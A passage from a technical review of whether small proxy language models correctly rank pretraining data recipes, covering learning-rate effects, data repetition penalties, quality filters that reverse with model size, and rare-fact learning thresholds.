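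There is much less published evidence for models above 10 billion parameters. Koh and colleagues used a 1-billion model to predict reasoning scores at 13 and 32 billion, and their measure tracked those scores well, with an average R² of 0.83 to 0.87 across their settings. But the models all trained on the same dataset, in varying amounts. It is useful to have a measure that rises steadily during training, especially since the 1-billion model's accuracy on competition mathematics was noisy and drifted the wrong way. But these results don't show that the measure would rank two datasets correctly at 32 billion. Their one comparison with a second dataset used a 1-billion model to predict results at only 7 billion.

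In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to choose a midtraining mixture for a 16-billion-parameter one. The larger model did better with that mixture than with the one their company's data team had tuned by hand. Both models are sparse and use only 1.4 billion parameters for each token, so the larger one stores more without doing more computation per token. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.92 over 12 mixtures between fully trained models and low-compute stand-ins, which were made by averaging the parameters of models that had each trained on one kind of data. That correlation doesn't measure whether small and large models agree.

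*Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (Choi, Sung and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest gap in size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its runs aimed to bring several narrow skills up to a set level and were very short, at about 100,000 tokens each for the 12-billion models on an even mixture. A fixed mixture found with *RegMix*'s method at 70 million reached that level with 40 per cent fewer tokens than an even mixture, over three seeds. As Choi and colleagues searched longer at 70 million, the mixtures kept improving at that size, but their results at 12 billion went up and down. The small model was therefore useful for separating good mixtures from indifferent ones, but not reliable for picking the best of the good ones.

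Magnusson and colleagues mention one larger controlled comparison in pretraining, the Pythia models, which go up to about 2 × 10²² operations but cover only two recipes. The *Olmix* method also helped set the training mixture for the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Developers therefore trust small proxies at this scale, but without 32-billion-parameter models trained on the rejected mixtures, nobody can say whether the proxies led to a good choice. None of these experiments ranks a set of pretraining recipes above 10 billion parameters.

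### From 1 billion parameters to the frontier

Within the tested range, there is strong evidence for using small experiments to choose training data. Several teams with different corpora and measures found that models far smaller than the target rank datasets in mostly the same order as the target does, and some of the apparent failures come from noise or a crude measure. Mistakes also tend to do little harm, because small models mostly misorder pairs of datasets that perform about equally well in the target. Most developers would otherwise rely on intuition, and in *RegMix* the data chosen using small models beat the human choice at both 1 and 7 billion parameters.

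But the 80 per cent figure comes from proxies that used a forty-fourth of their target's compute. For a target run of 10²⁶ operations, the same ratio would require a proxy run of about 2 × 10²⁴. At DataDecide's 100 tokens per parameter, that proxy would have about 60 billion parameters and use nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the largest models in the suite. Real proxies usually use a much smaller fraction of their target's compute. Even at the same ratio, accuracy may not be as high for larger models, since the best mixture may change with model size.

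The 80 per cent figure also depends on which candidates were compared. DataDecide's 300 pairs include many easy ones, such as an old web corpus against a recent, heavily filtered one. A company that has already thrown out the weak options compares recipes that are closer in quality. In the bell-curve model, if the candidates' true differences are half as large and the proxy's errors stay the same size, decision accuracy falls from 80 to about 69 per cent. But a company can also average more runs and use better tests than Magnusson and colleagues did, which would raise accuracy. These experiments don't determine whether the true rate at frontier scale is above or below 80 per cent.

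Safety researchers have a further reason not to apply this figure to their own work. These experiments measured loss, multiple-choice accuracy and performance on short problems in subjects like mathematics and coding. Belenki and colleagues state that they did not investigate safety criteria, and none of the other experiments measured whether a model deceives, refuses or follows instructions it shouldn't. The data recipes also differ from safety interventions. Replacing one web corpus with another changes much of the training text, whereas a safety intervention may add or remove around 1 per cent of it and target a behaviour that appears only after post-training. DataDecide includes no interventions of this kind, so it can't show how often their effects carry over to a large model.

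## Reversals caused by experimental settings

A data recipe that wins in a small model may lose in a large one for reasons other than size. The large run usually has a different learning rate, and because it is longer, it repeats scarce sources more times. Premise 2 is that incidental settings like these do not decide which recipe wins. The simplest test is to change one setting while keeping the model size fixed. If the ranking flips, a similar flip between a small and a large model is weak evidence that scale was the cause.

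### Learning rates that change the winner

Wang and colleagues ran this test on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and a variant with stricter deduplication. DCLM drops a document if more than 15 per cent of its characters fall in repeated five-word sequences. The variant lowers that limit to 8 per cent and tightens the limits for sequences of six to ten words. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on each corpus at two similar learning rates, both close to the best for that model, with three seeds each. At the lower rate, the model trained on DCLM had the better validation loss and the better average score on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the ranking reversed. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because DCLM does best at lower rates and the stricter variant does best at higher rates.

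The problem isn't confined to very small models. Another experiment used Pythia models with 1 billion parameters, trained on six mixtures of a web corpus that contained different amounts of unusual text. Text counted as unusual if a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicted it poorly. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, the mixture with 30 per cent unusual text looked best. When each mixture was trained at its own best learning rate, that mixture finished more than 0.05 behind the one with 50 per cent. The best and worst tuned mixtures differed by only a little over 0.2, so the error was not trivial.

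A data team that trains all its proxy models at one fixed learning rate may see what looks like a reversal with scale once the training team tunes the large model. DataDecide also used fixed settings for all its recipes, so some of its apparent agreements and errors may depend on those settings.

### Why the learning rate matters

Wang and colleagues explain the flips by looking at a single training step. If the step is small, a Taylor expansion gives the change in validation loss approximately as

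$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,(v\cdot g) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,(g^{\top} H g)$$

Here η is the learning rate. The gradient g contains the slope of the training loss with respect to each parameter, and v is the corresponding gradient of the validation loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, which describes how v changes as the parameters change.

The first term is the gain from moving in a useful direction. The product v·g, which Wang and colleagues call gradient alignment, is large when a correction that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. This tends to happen when the training text resembles the validation text. The second term usually reduces this gain, because the correction relies on slopes at the starting point, and the step overshoots if those slopes change quickly along the way. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first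 term but quadruples the second.

Write a for the alignment and b for the curvature term gᵀHg. In this invented example, recipe A has a = 1.0 and b = 10, while recipe B has a = 0.9 and b = 6:

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better recipe |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.02 | −0.0180 | −0.0168 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0375 | −0.0375 | tie |
| 0.10 | −0.0500 | −0.0600 | B |

The ranking reverses at η = 2(a_A − a_B)/(b_A − b_B) = 0.05. If the two alignments were closer, it would reverse at an even lower η, so recipes of similar quality are the easiest to misrank.

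The expansion explains why rankings flip, but not which learning rate ranks recipes correctly. In the example, A's best rate is 0.10, which lowers the loss by 0.050, and B's is 0.15, which lowers it by 0.0675. B is better when each recipe uses its best rate, but a very low rate would favour A. In general, a very low rate ranks recipes by a, while tuning the rate for each recipe ranks them by a²/2b. The two rankings agree only if curvature differs little between recipes or tends to be lower in those with larger a.

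### Training proxies at a very low rate

In experiments, they agree well. Wang and colleagues propose training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, or about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for language models. They tested this on their 23 recipes: ten variations on the Pile, a multi-source collection; three well-known web corpora; the six mixtures described above; and four deduplicated variants of DCLM. The proxies came from three model families and had 70 or 125 million parameters. The main targets had 774 million and 1 billion parameters, and the team tuned learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each target and recipe. (Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, which limits how closely the model can fit particular documents.) The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

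At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75. At learning rates under 10⁻⁴, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy. It exceeded 0.95 between the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 proxy and the 1-billion-parameter target. In the previous section's bell-curve model, these correlations correspond to fewer than 78, more than 88 and more than 90 per cent of pairs in the right order, respectively. A team that tried only the first few recipes suggested by a proxy trained at a standard rate could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than necessary.

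Another measurement supports the alignment explanation. Wang and colleagues added up the alignment term over the first 2,000 steps of each proxy run. Even at high learning rates, this sum had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned target's ranking, while the correlation for the proxies' own losses fell below 0.4. But some of the improvement at low rates may simply come from a reduction in the noise that threatens premise 1, since smaller corrections make runs with different seeds more alike.

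Other settings mattered much less. With a low learning rate, correlations stayed above 0.90 across batch sizes from 32 to 256 and weight decay values from 0.001 to 1. In a smaller test with 14 recipes and a 410-million-parameter target, correlations stayed above 0.85 across 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem, but only for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second is trained. They show that if two datasets differ in the best validation loss they could ever produce, a wide enough network trained for long enough at a low enough learning rate will, on average, rank them correctly. The proof assumes noise-free answers, but in ordinary text the same words can have many continuations. It also requires training until the network has nearly finished learning, and language models trained at a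 learning rate of 10⁻⁶ stop far short of that. The theorem makes the method more plausible, but the evidence that it works for language models comes from the correlations.

Those correlations come from targets of at most 1 billion parameters and from runs that used each document once. Wang and colleagues leave for future work repeated data, changes of mixture during training, and the best ratio of proxy to target size. A proxy trained at such a low learning rate also learns much less than an ordinary model of its size. This matters little when the measured outcome is loss, but a safety team could not use such a proxy to study behaviour that only a competent model shows.

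### What repeated text is worth

Repetition is the more serious gap, because long runs often exhaust their best sources. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues gave what became the standard account of training on repeated data. At a fixed amount of compute, they found that up to about four passes over a dataset were as good as training on new text, and that further passes added less and less. Their formula replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number:

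$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to experiments. If R* is 15, for example, 4 passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7U new tokens, and 40 passes are worth as much as one pass over 14.9U. The effective number of tokens never falls as R rises, so the formula can't describe cases where extra passes make a model worse.

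Such models exist. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. With many passes over little text, the loss on held-out text rose, because the models were overfitting, or learning details of the training documents that don't carry over to new ones. Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens as if they were new and then add a penalty. In its simplest form, for a model with N parameters, the penalty is

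$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model size doubles the penalty, and so does halving the amount of unique text. Even this version fits Muennighoff and colleagues' own data better than the 2023 formula does. It also gives two separate reasons why a small experiment with scarce data can mislead: the full run may make more passes over the scarce source, and a larger model suffers more from the same number of passes.

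### Proxies that repeat a source too rarely

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, isolated the first reason by shortening the training run while keeping the model size fixed. They mixed a small, good source with web text that never repeated, and looked for the share of the good source that gave the lowest loss on held-out text of the same kind at each of five model sizes between 30 million and 1.17 billion parameters.

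One of the good sources was WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens. A run of 234 million tokens makes only two passes over WikiText, even if it uses no other data. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best share of WikiText was 100 per cent in that short run but 15 per cent in the full run of 3.74 billion tokens. A team that copied the share from the short run would set it 85 percentage points too high.

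The remedy is to shrink the source along with the run. Let T be the number of tokens in the full run, h the source's share and n its size. If a test uses 1/S of the tokens and keeps only 1/S of the source, then

$$\text{passes} = \frac{(T/S)\times h}{n/S} = \frac{T\times h}{n}$$

Because S cancels, the test makes as many passes over its part of the source as the full run makes over the whole source, whatever the share. With S = 16, the predicted share of WikiText was off by only 0.10.

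Their other source, 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed, shows what happens in more detail. These are the best shares for the 1.17-billion-parameter model, with the number of passes that each one implies:

| Training tokens | Best share, all of PubMed | Passes | Best share, PubMed cut in proportion | Passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 240 million | 90% | 1.8 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 480 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% | 1.6 |
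| 960 million | 30% | 2.4 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 1.92 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 3.84 billion (full run) | 20% | 6.4 | 20% | 6.4 |

In the shortest run with all of PubMed, a 90 per cent share is 216 million tokens, or 1.8 passes. In the full run, the same share would be 3.46 billion tokens, or 28.8 passes, when the best number of passes is 6.4. Cutting PubMed to 7.5 million tokens for the short run avoids this mistake and reduces the error in the predicted share from 0.70 to 0.15. But the predicted share is now too low, at 5 per cent instead of 20, and would give only 1.6 passes in the full run.

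Lovelace and colleagues' penalty may explain this. Cutting the source to a sixteenth without shrinking the model keeps R the same but makes N/U 16 times larger. The test model therefore overfits its few abstracts sooner than it would the full set, and does best with fewer passes. If this is right, the model should shrink along with the data, which Zhou and colleagues did not try.

Matching repetitions didn't always help. For the 30-million-parameter model, it increased the error from 0.25 to 0.55 on WikiText and from 0.30 to 0.50 on PubMed. In the full run, that model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText, and Zhou and colleagues think that a sixteenth of the source gave it too little unique text to learn from. Teams can also skip matching if they have the compute for several runs of different lengths and extend the trend. At 1.17 billion parameters, a line through three unmatched runs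 predicted the share of WikiText to within 0.05, while a line through three matched ones was off by 0.22. But one run at each of three lengths uses a total of 44 per cent of the full run's tokens, compared with 6 per cent for a single matched test.

Most of these results come from one run per setting. When Zhou and colleagues repeated ten of the PubMed runs with new seeds, the loss changed by less than 0.01, so noise is unlikely to explain an error of 0.85. The "best" share is best only for loss on the good source, and a developer who wants a general model might prefer a different share.

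### Extra passes that help only the smaller model

The second reason, that larger models suffer more from the same repetition, can produce a true reversal. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on a fixed pool of 100 million tokens, which always made up 80 per cent of the training text. More passes therefore meant a longer run. With text drawn from Wikipedia, these were the average losses:

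| Model size | 24 passes | 36 passes | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 35 million | 3.005 | 2.941 | 36 passes, by 0.064 |
| 80 million | 2.905 | 3.044 | 24 passes, by 0.139 |
| Change with size | −0.100 | +0.103 | |

At each number of passes, both models saw the same amount of the same data, so a difference in how often they repeated it can't explain the reversal. Each average comes from three or four seeds whose losses differed by about 0.01 or less, so noise can't explain it either.

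Wang and Kanamori state the condition for a reversal exactly. Let m be the lead of the higher count in the smaller model, and let δ be the change in loss at a given count when the model grows. The ranking reverses if

$$\delta(36) - \delta(24) > m$$

Here the left side is 0.103 + 0.100 = 0.203 and m is 0.064, so 24 passes win by 0.139. Although the condition is only arithmetic, it shows that runs at 35 million parameters can measure m but not δ, which requires a second model size.

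The effect was much larger at 520 million parameters. On a corpus of mathematics and code, 16 passes gave a loss only 0.007 lower than 8 passes at 50 million parameters. At 520 million, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 in each of two experiments, with half as much training, and did better in all twelve pairs of runs. On legal cases, the best of the tested counts fell from 48 passes at 35 million parameters to 24 at 80 million and 12 at 520 million. Using 24 passes at 520 million would give a loss 2.49 higher than using 12, or a perplexity about 12 times as high.

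More passes also meant longer training, so length might have been the cause. Wang and Kanamori checked this with 50-million-parameter models that all trained on 4 billion tokens. Loss on mathematics and code was 0.978 with 32 passes and 0.748 with 16, so training with more repetition did worse even at equal length. However, the run with fewer passes also had more web text in place of the repeated material, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. In the main runs for this corpus, loss on general web text kept falling while loss on the repeated material rose, so a team that monitored only general loss would have missed the damage.

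As models grew, the best number of passes fell predictably enough to be useful. Wang and Kanamori extended the trends from models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to choose three pass counts for each of two corpora, the legal cases and a set of PubMed texts. At both 200 and 520 million parameters, these three included the best of the seven originally tested. This is encouraging, although at 520 million a fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 passes would have done equally well.

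### What better design can remove

Experimental settings cause the flips between DCLM and its stricter variant. The flips occur at a single model size, and tuning the learning rate separately for each recipe stops them from causing disagreement between proxy and target. Using a very low learning rate instead takes less compute and has worked for single-pass training of models with up to 1 billion parameters.

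Two good experiments on repetition seem to contradict each other. Wang and Kanamori found that larger models do best with fewer passes. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found the same when the amount of training data was fixed, but the opposite when they kept the number of tokens per parameter constant. In the second design, both the training run and the pool of good text grew in proportion to the model. They tested one to seven passes over code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, and the best number of passes rose mildly with model size (correlation 0.40).

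The penalty formula accounts for most of the disagreement. When the pool stays at 100 million tokens, N/U grows with the model, and so does the harm from each extra pass. When the pool grows with the model, N/U stays constant and larger models have no extra penalty. Both experiments can therefore be right, because one kept the pool fixed as models grew and the other enlarged it. The formula doesn't explain everything, though, because when Li and colleagues varied the pool fourfold at a fixed model size, the best number of passes hardly changed.

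A developer usually has a fixed pool of data and wants to train a larger model than the proxy, so the best proxy design shrinks the model, the training run and the pool by the same factor. In the earlier example, a 10-billion-token source makes up 1 per cent of an 18-trillion-token run, which makes 18 passes over it. A proxy with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should have only about 11 million tokens of that source, so that it also makes 18 passes. If Li and colleagues' trend continues, the best number of passes for such a proxy would be slightly too low for the large model, which is safer than too high. Nobody has published a test of this at anything close to 18 trillion tokens.

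A proportional proxy may predict the right number of passes for the large model, but Wang and Kanamori's reversal still holds in one sense, because 36 passes over the same 100 million tokens helped one model and hurt another. Different training settings might still move the crossover. Wang and Kanamori used one learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1 at every size, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the 2023 work on repetition also fixed weight decay at 0.1. Raising it to 1.0 cut Lovelace and colleagues' penalty constant by about 70 per cent. If the benefit of extra passes stayed the same, a model would have to be about 3.3 times larger to suffer the same harm, so the reversal would still happen, but at a larger model size.

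Zhou and colleagues' full-length runs also show a difference between small and large models that matching repetitions can't remove. All five models trained on the same 3.74 billion tokens, so any given share of WikiText meant the same number of passes for each. The best share was 75 per cent at 30 million parameters, 35 per cent at 124 million, 20 per cent at 345 million and 15 per cent at both 757 million and 1.17 billion. A mixture with 75 per cent WikiText is therefore better than one with 15 per cent for the smallest model but worse for the largest, even though each mixture gives both models exactly the same text. Zhou and colleagues tuned the learning rate less thoroughly for the largest models, but that is unlikely to account for a fivefold change in the best share. The number of training tokens per parameter also fell from about 125 to 3 as the models grew, so the runs don't completely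 isolate the effect of size.

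## Quality filters that help small models and hold back large ones

Quality filters produce a pattern much like the one Zhou and colleagues found with WikiText. A strict filter improves a small model, but a large model that trains for long enough on the same web crawl can do better with no filter. This is the clearest published example of an effect reversing with model size, so it is the strongest evidence against premise 3, that no factor that varies with model size changes the sign of an effect.

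### What a quality filter removes

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, many of them badly formatted or uninformative. Simple rules can remove pages that are in the wrong language or that repeat the same lines over and over. Stricter pipelines add a classifier. Developers train it to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages, use it to score every page, and keep only the top share. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of a page x under an ideal classifier as

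$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two p's are the probabilities of that page among the trusted documents and on the web at large. A page therefore scores well partly by being unlike the rest of the web. When the team trained 350-million-parameter models on more and more selective data, accuracy on school science questions generally rose. But for most trusted sets, the loss on the trusted documents themselves eventually got worse. Their explanation is that these filters work mainly by removing bad text, not by finding text that resembles the trusted set.

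Filtering out most of a web crawl helps when compute is limited. A training run of 20 billion tokens can cover less than a ten-thousandth of a 240-trillion-token crawl, so every bad page takes the place of a better one, and even a very strict filter leaves plenty of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on pages selected for their resemblance to benchmark questions reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the compute that the unfiltered pool required.

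Strict filtering has a larger downside in a long training run, because the model repeats the filtered text many times instead of seeing more new text. The most strictly filtered tenth of Nemotron-CC, one of the corpora used, has only 630 billion tokens, so a run of 15 trillion tokens would have to make 24 passes over it.

### Early evidence that filters can be too strict

Gao (2021) found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that aggressive filtering could make a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao guessed that selecting too hard for a classifier's score harms the real objective.

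In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that how strictly to filter depends on compute. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and on the 10 per cent that a popular filter rated best. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 tests. After about 450 million, the model trained on unfiltered data was more accurate. By then the filtered run had used each pair about 35 times, and they argue that a fresh mediocre pair had become more useful than another repeat of a good one. Model size was fixed, so this comparison shows a reversal with training length only.

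Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar trend in language models without repeating any data. They compared keeping the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of Nemotron-CC, and fitted the best percentage to compute C:

$$F_{\text{best}} = 4\times10^{-5}\times C^{0.25}$$

The best share rises by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in compute, from 4 per cent at 10²⁰ operations to about 22 per cent at 10²³. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the models behind the fit used at most about 10²² operations. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with an ordinary quality classifier, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and found no clear sign of it after allowing for noise.

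### From worst dataset to best

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked how good a model each dataset could produce if compute were no obstacle. For a dataset D, they looked for

$$\mathcal{L}^{*}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \text{loss}(D, M, N)$$

where M is the number of parameters and N the length of training. Nobody can run this search on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and applied the filters to each sample. The filtered text therefore shrank in proportion to the pool, which is the kind of design the previous section recommended. For the smallest pool, they compared these datasets:

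| Dataset | What the filter removes | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered pool | nothing | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop-word filter | pages with fewer than two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition filter | pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English filter | pages that a classifier does not rate as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
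| RefinedWeb | pages that fail any of these rules or several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | also duplicates and pages with low classifier scores | 2.1% | 14 million |

The researchers trained models of several sizes on each dataset for many different lengths of time, repeating the data as needed, and tuned the weight decay. They measured the average loss on three other collections, two of filtered web text and one of model-written text. If anything, this choice of test data should favour the filtered datasets.

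Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on four of the five filtered datasets, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five once training was long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. As compute increased, the pool went from worst to best when datasets were ranked by their lowest loss at each level. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but similar.

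Lack of text is clearly part of the reason. DCLM-Baseline's 14 million tokens are very few for a model of any size, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of it, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered pool still gave better results. But scarcity alone can't explain the reversal, because the 15-million-parameter model trained on the same datasets and did better with most of the filters. Excessive repetition of the filtered data can't fully explain it either, because the training length could be set to whatever worked best for each dataset.

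The 330-million threshold applies only to the smallest pool. A model with 80 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered 670-million-token pool than on RefinedWeb, but according to the fitted curves, it would never do so on the 10-billion-token pool. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Overtaking RefinedWeb with a pool 15 times larger took about 150 times as much compute, roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations instead of 4 × 10¹⁸. Some of the crossovers in the larger comparison are short extrapolations from runs that stopped before the curves met.

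### Adding junk on purpose

The result is surprising because much of what the filters remove looks useless. To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. One was random sequences drawn from 10,000 invented words, each a random string of three to eight letters. The other was extra Common Crawl pages with their words shuffled, up to eight times the size of the original pool.

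Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. Larger models trained with the random strings did almost as well as those trained on the plain pool. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, every dataset with shuffled pages except the largest gave a lower loss than the plain pool. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" close together, so a model can learn that they are related.

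The shuffled pages may also help partly by reducing repetition. Eleven billion tokens is about 16 passes over the plain pool, but only 5 or 6 when shuffled pages totaling twice its size are added. Random strings reduce repetition too, but they did not bring the same consistent gains, which suggests that the shuffled pages contain something useful.

The shuffled pages did cancel the enlarged dataset's advantage on the first token of a document, where the model cannot yet tell whether the page is in normal order. Mohri and colleagues expect this to persist in larger models, but it hardly matters for most uses.

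### Why size might make junk harmless

Their theoretical model is a linear network that has to learn several tasks at once, some of which can stand for junk. Its rank r, the number of independent patterns it can represent, plays the part of model size. If the inputs of different tasks don't overlap, the lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the ρ patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. The network fits the r strongest patterns and gives up the rest.

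Suppose two useful tasks have strengths 3 and 1, a junk task has strength 2, and each task has its own separate pattern. A rank-2 network fits only the two strongest tasks, so it learns the junk task instead of the weaker useful one, and filtering out the junk would help. A rank-3 network fits all three tasks, so the filter makes no difference.

On its own, the theorem predicts that a filter's benefit fades to zero, which explains how junk could stop doing harm but not how it could start to help. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so filtering never leaves the network short of useful text. For filtering to make a large model worse, the discarded pages must also contain something that the remaining pages lack.

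Some text would presumably hurt a model of any size. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. In a second simple model, Mohri and colleagues let q be the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer, and k the fraction of wrong examples a filter keeps divided by the fraction of right ones it keeps. The filter then lowers the loss by

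$$-\ln\big(q + (1-q)\,k\big)$$

A filter with k = 0.5 gains 0.29 if half the examples are right, but only 0.025 if 95 per cent are. If k is above 1, the filter makes the model worse. A filter for dangerous knowledge does this deliberately, by removing text because it is correct. To estimate q, the team had GPT-5 mini judge pages that shared keywords with exam questions in religion, astronomy, biology and genetics. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. This is reassuring for those four subjects, but they have distinctive vocabulary and are a small sample of the web.

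### The forecast for the whole crawl

The crossover at 10²¹ operations or less was observed, at least for the points where the curves met, but the claim about the full 240-trillion-token crawl is a forecast. Mohri and colleagues made that forecast in two ways, fixing training first at 600 tokens per parameter and then at four passes over the pool. Both forecasts have the unfiltered crawl overtaking RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations.

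The two methods agree on compute but describe very different models. By the usual compute rule, a run of 10³⁰ operations at 600 tokens per parameter would train about 17 trillion parameters and make around 40 passes over the crawl. With the same compute but only four passes, it would train about 170 trillion. The agreement on compute is encouraging, but both methods rely on the same measured crossovers, and the forecast extends them to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested. If the exponent that links compute to pool size were off by 0.1, the answer would change by a factor of less than 3, but a change in the trend itself would matter far more. *InfoLaw* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because it found that ordinary scaling laws made larger and larger errors as compute grew when data varied in quality and was repeated.

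The full crawl also contains many duplicates, which are rare in a small random sample of it. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that near-duplicates rose from 33 to 83 per cent of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from 20 times as much of Common Crawl. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but their experiments can't test this.

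A training run of 10³⁰ operations would use about 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, and at that rate such a run would happen between late 2029 and early 2031. It may happen later, because longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

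Extended to 100 per cent, Mizrahi and colleagues' formula gives a much earlier date. It reaches that level at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute. But they warn that another curve may fit better near 100 per cent, and their "unfiltered" corpus had already been cleaned and deduplicated. A developer could therefore have good reason to drop the final quality classifier long before it made sense to train on the raw crawl.

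### What to do with filters now

At lower compute, repeating good text can still beat using more text of lower quality. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline with one pass over a version of RefinedWeb ten times its size. DCLM-Baseline did better at every level of compute they tried, up to 1.9 × 10²² operations (a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens). This result depended on the training settings. At the largest size, doubling the weight decay raised the score for ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523.

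This doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues. Fang and colleagues stopped after one pass over the larger dataset, whereas Mohri and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model needed about ten passes over the 10-billion-token pool before dropping the filter helped. Fang and colleagues' less strictly filtered option, RefinedWeb, also still excludes 87 per cent of the crawl by Mohri and colleagues' count. Fang and colleagues themselves expect a few passes over RefinedWeb to beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline once data is much scarcer than compute.

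No one seems to have directly replicated the crossover yet. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, using models with 80 million active parameters. One pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline, but they think a filter of intermediate strictness would probably beat both. This supports the idea that models run out of useful text under strict filters, though it doesn't show that the best choice changes with model size. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (July 2026) also found mixed effects from discarding failed attempts, but it studied a different stage of training, the fine-tuning of AI agents.

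Jha and colleagues also found that repeated data hurts sparse models more than dense ones with the same number of active parameters. Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models. A strict filter might therefore start to hurt a sparse model at lower compute than they forecast, but the unfiltered crawl would also be less useful if the model had to train on it many times.

For now, a developer has little reason to train on raw Common Crawl. Mizrahi and colleagues still found a benefit from filtering at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, where the average score was 64.8 per cent with the DCLM-Baseline filter and 63.3 per cent with RefinedWeb alone. Most of the gain came from exam questions, where accuracy rose from 54.6 to 63.1 per cent, while several other tests showed no gain. The more immediate risk is that a team picks the filter strictness that works best for its small proxy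 model and keeps it for the full run. Testing several levels of strictness at several model sizes, with the data pool cut in proportion, would at least show whether the best level changes with model size.

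## Capacity limits and the best mixture at each size

In Mohri and colleagues' theoretical model, junk can displace useful text in a small network. Useful text can also be displaced if it is rare. A small proxy model may then show no benefit from a source that a larger model would learn well, and a team that trusts the proxy will leave the source out.

### A threshold for learning rare facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text. The models followed the Pythia design and had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, in sentences whose order and wording change every time. To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's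 birthplace is", and counted only exact answers.

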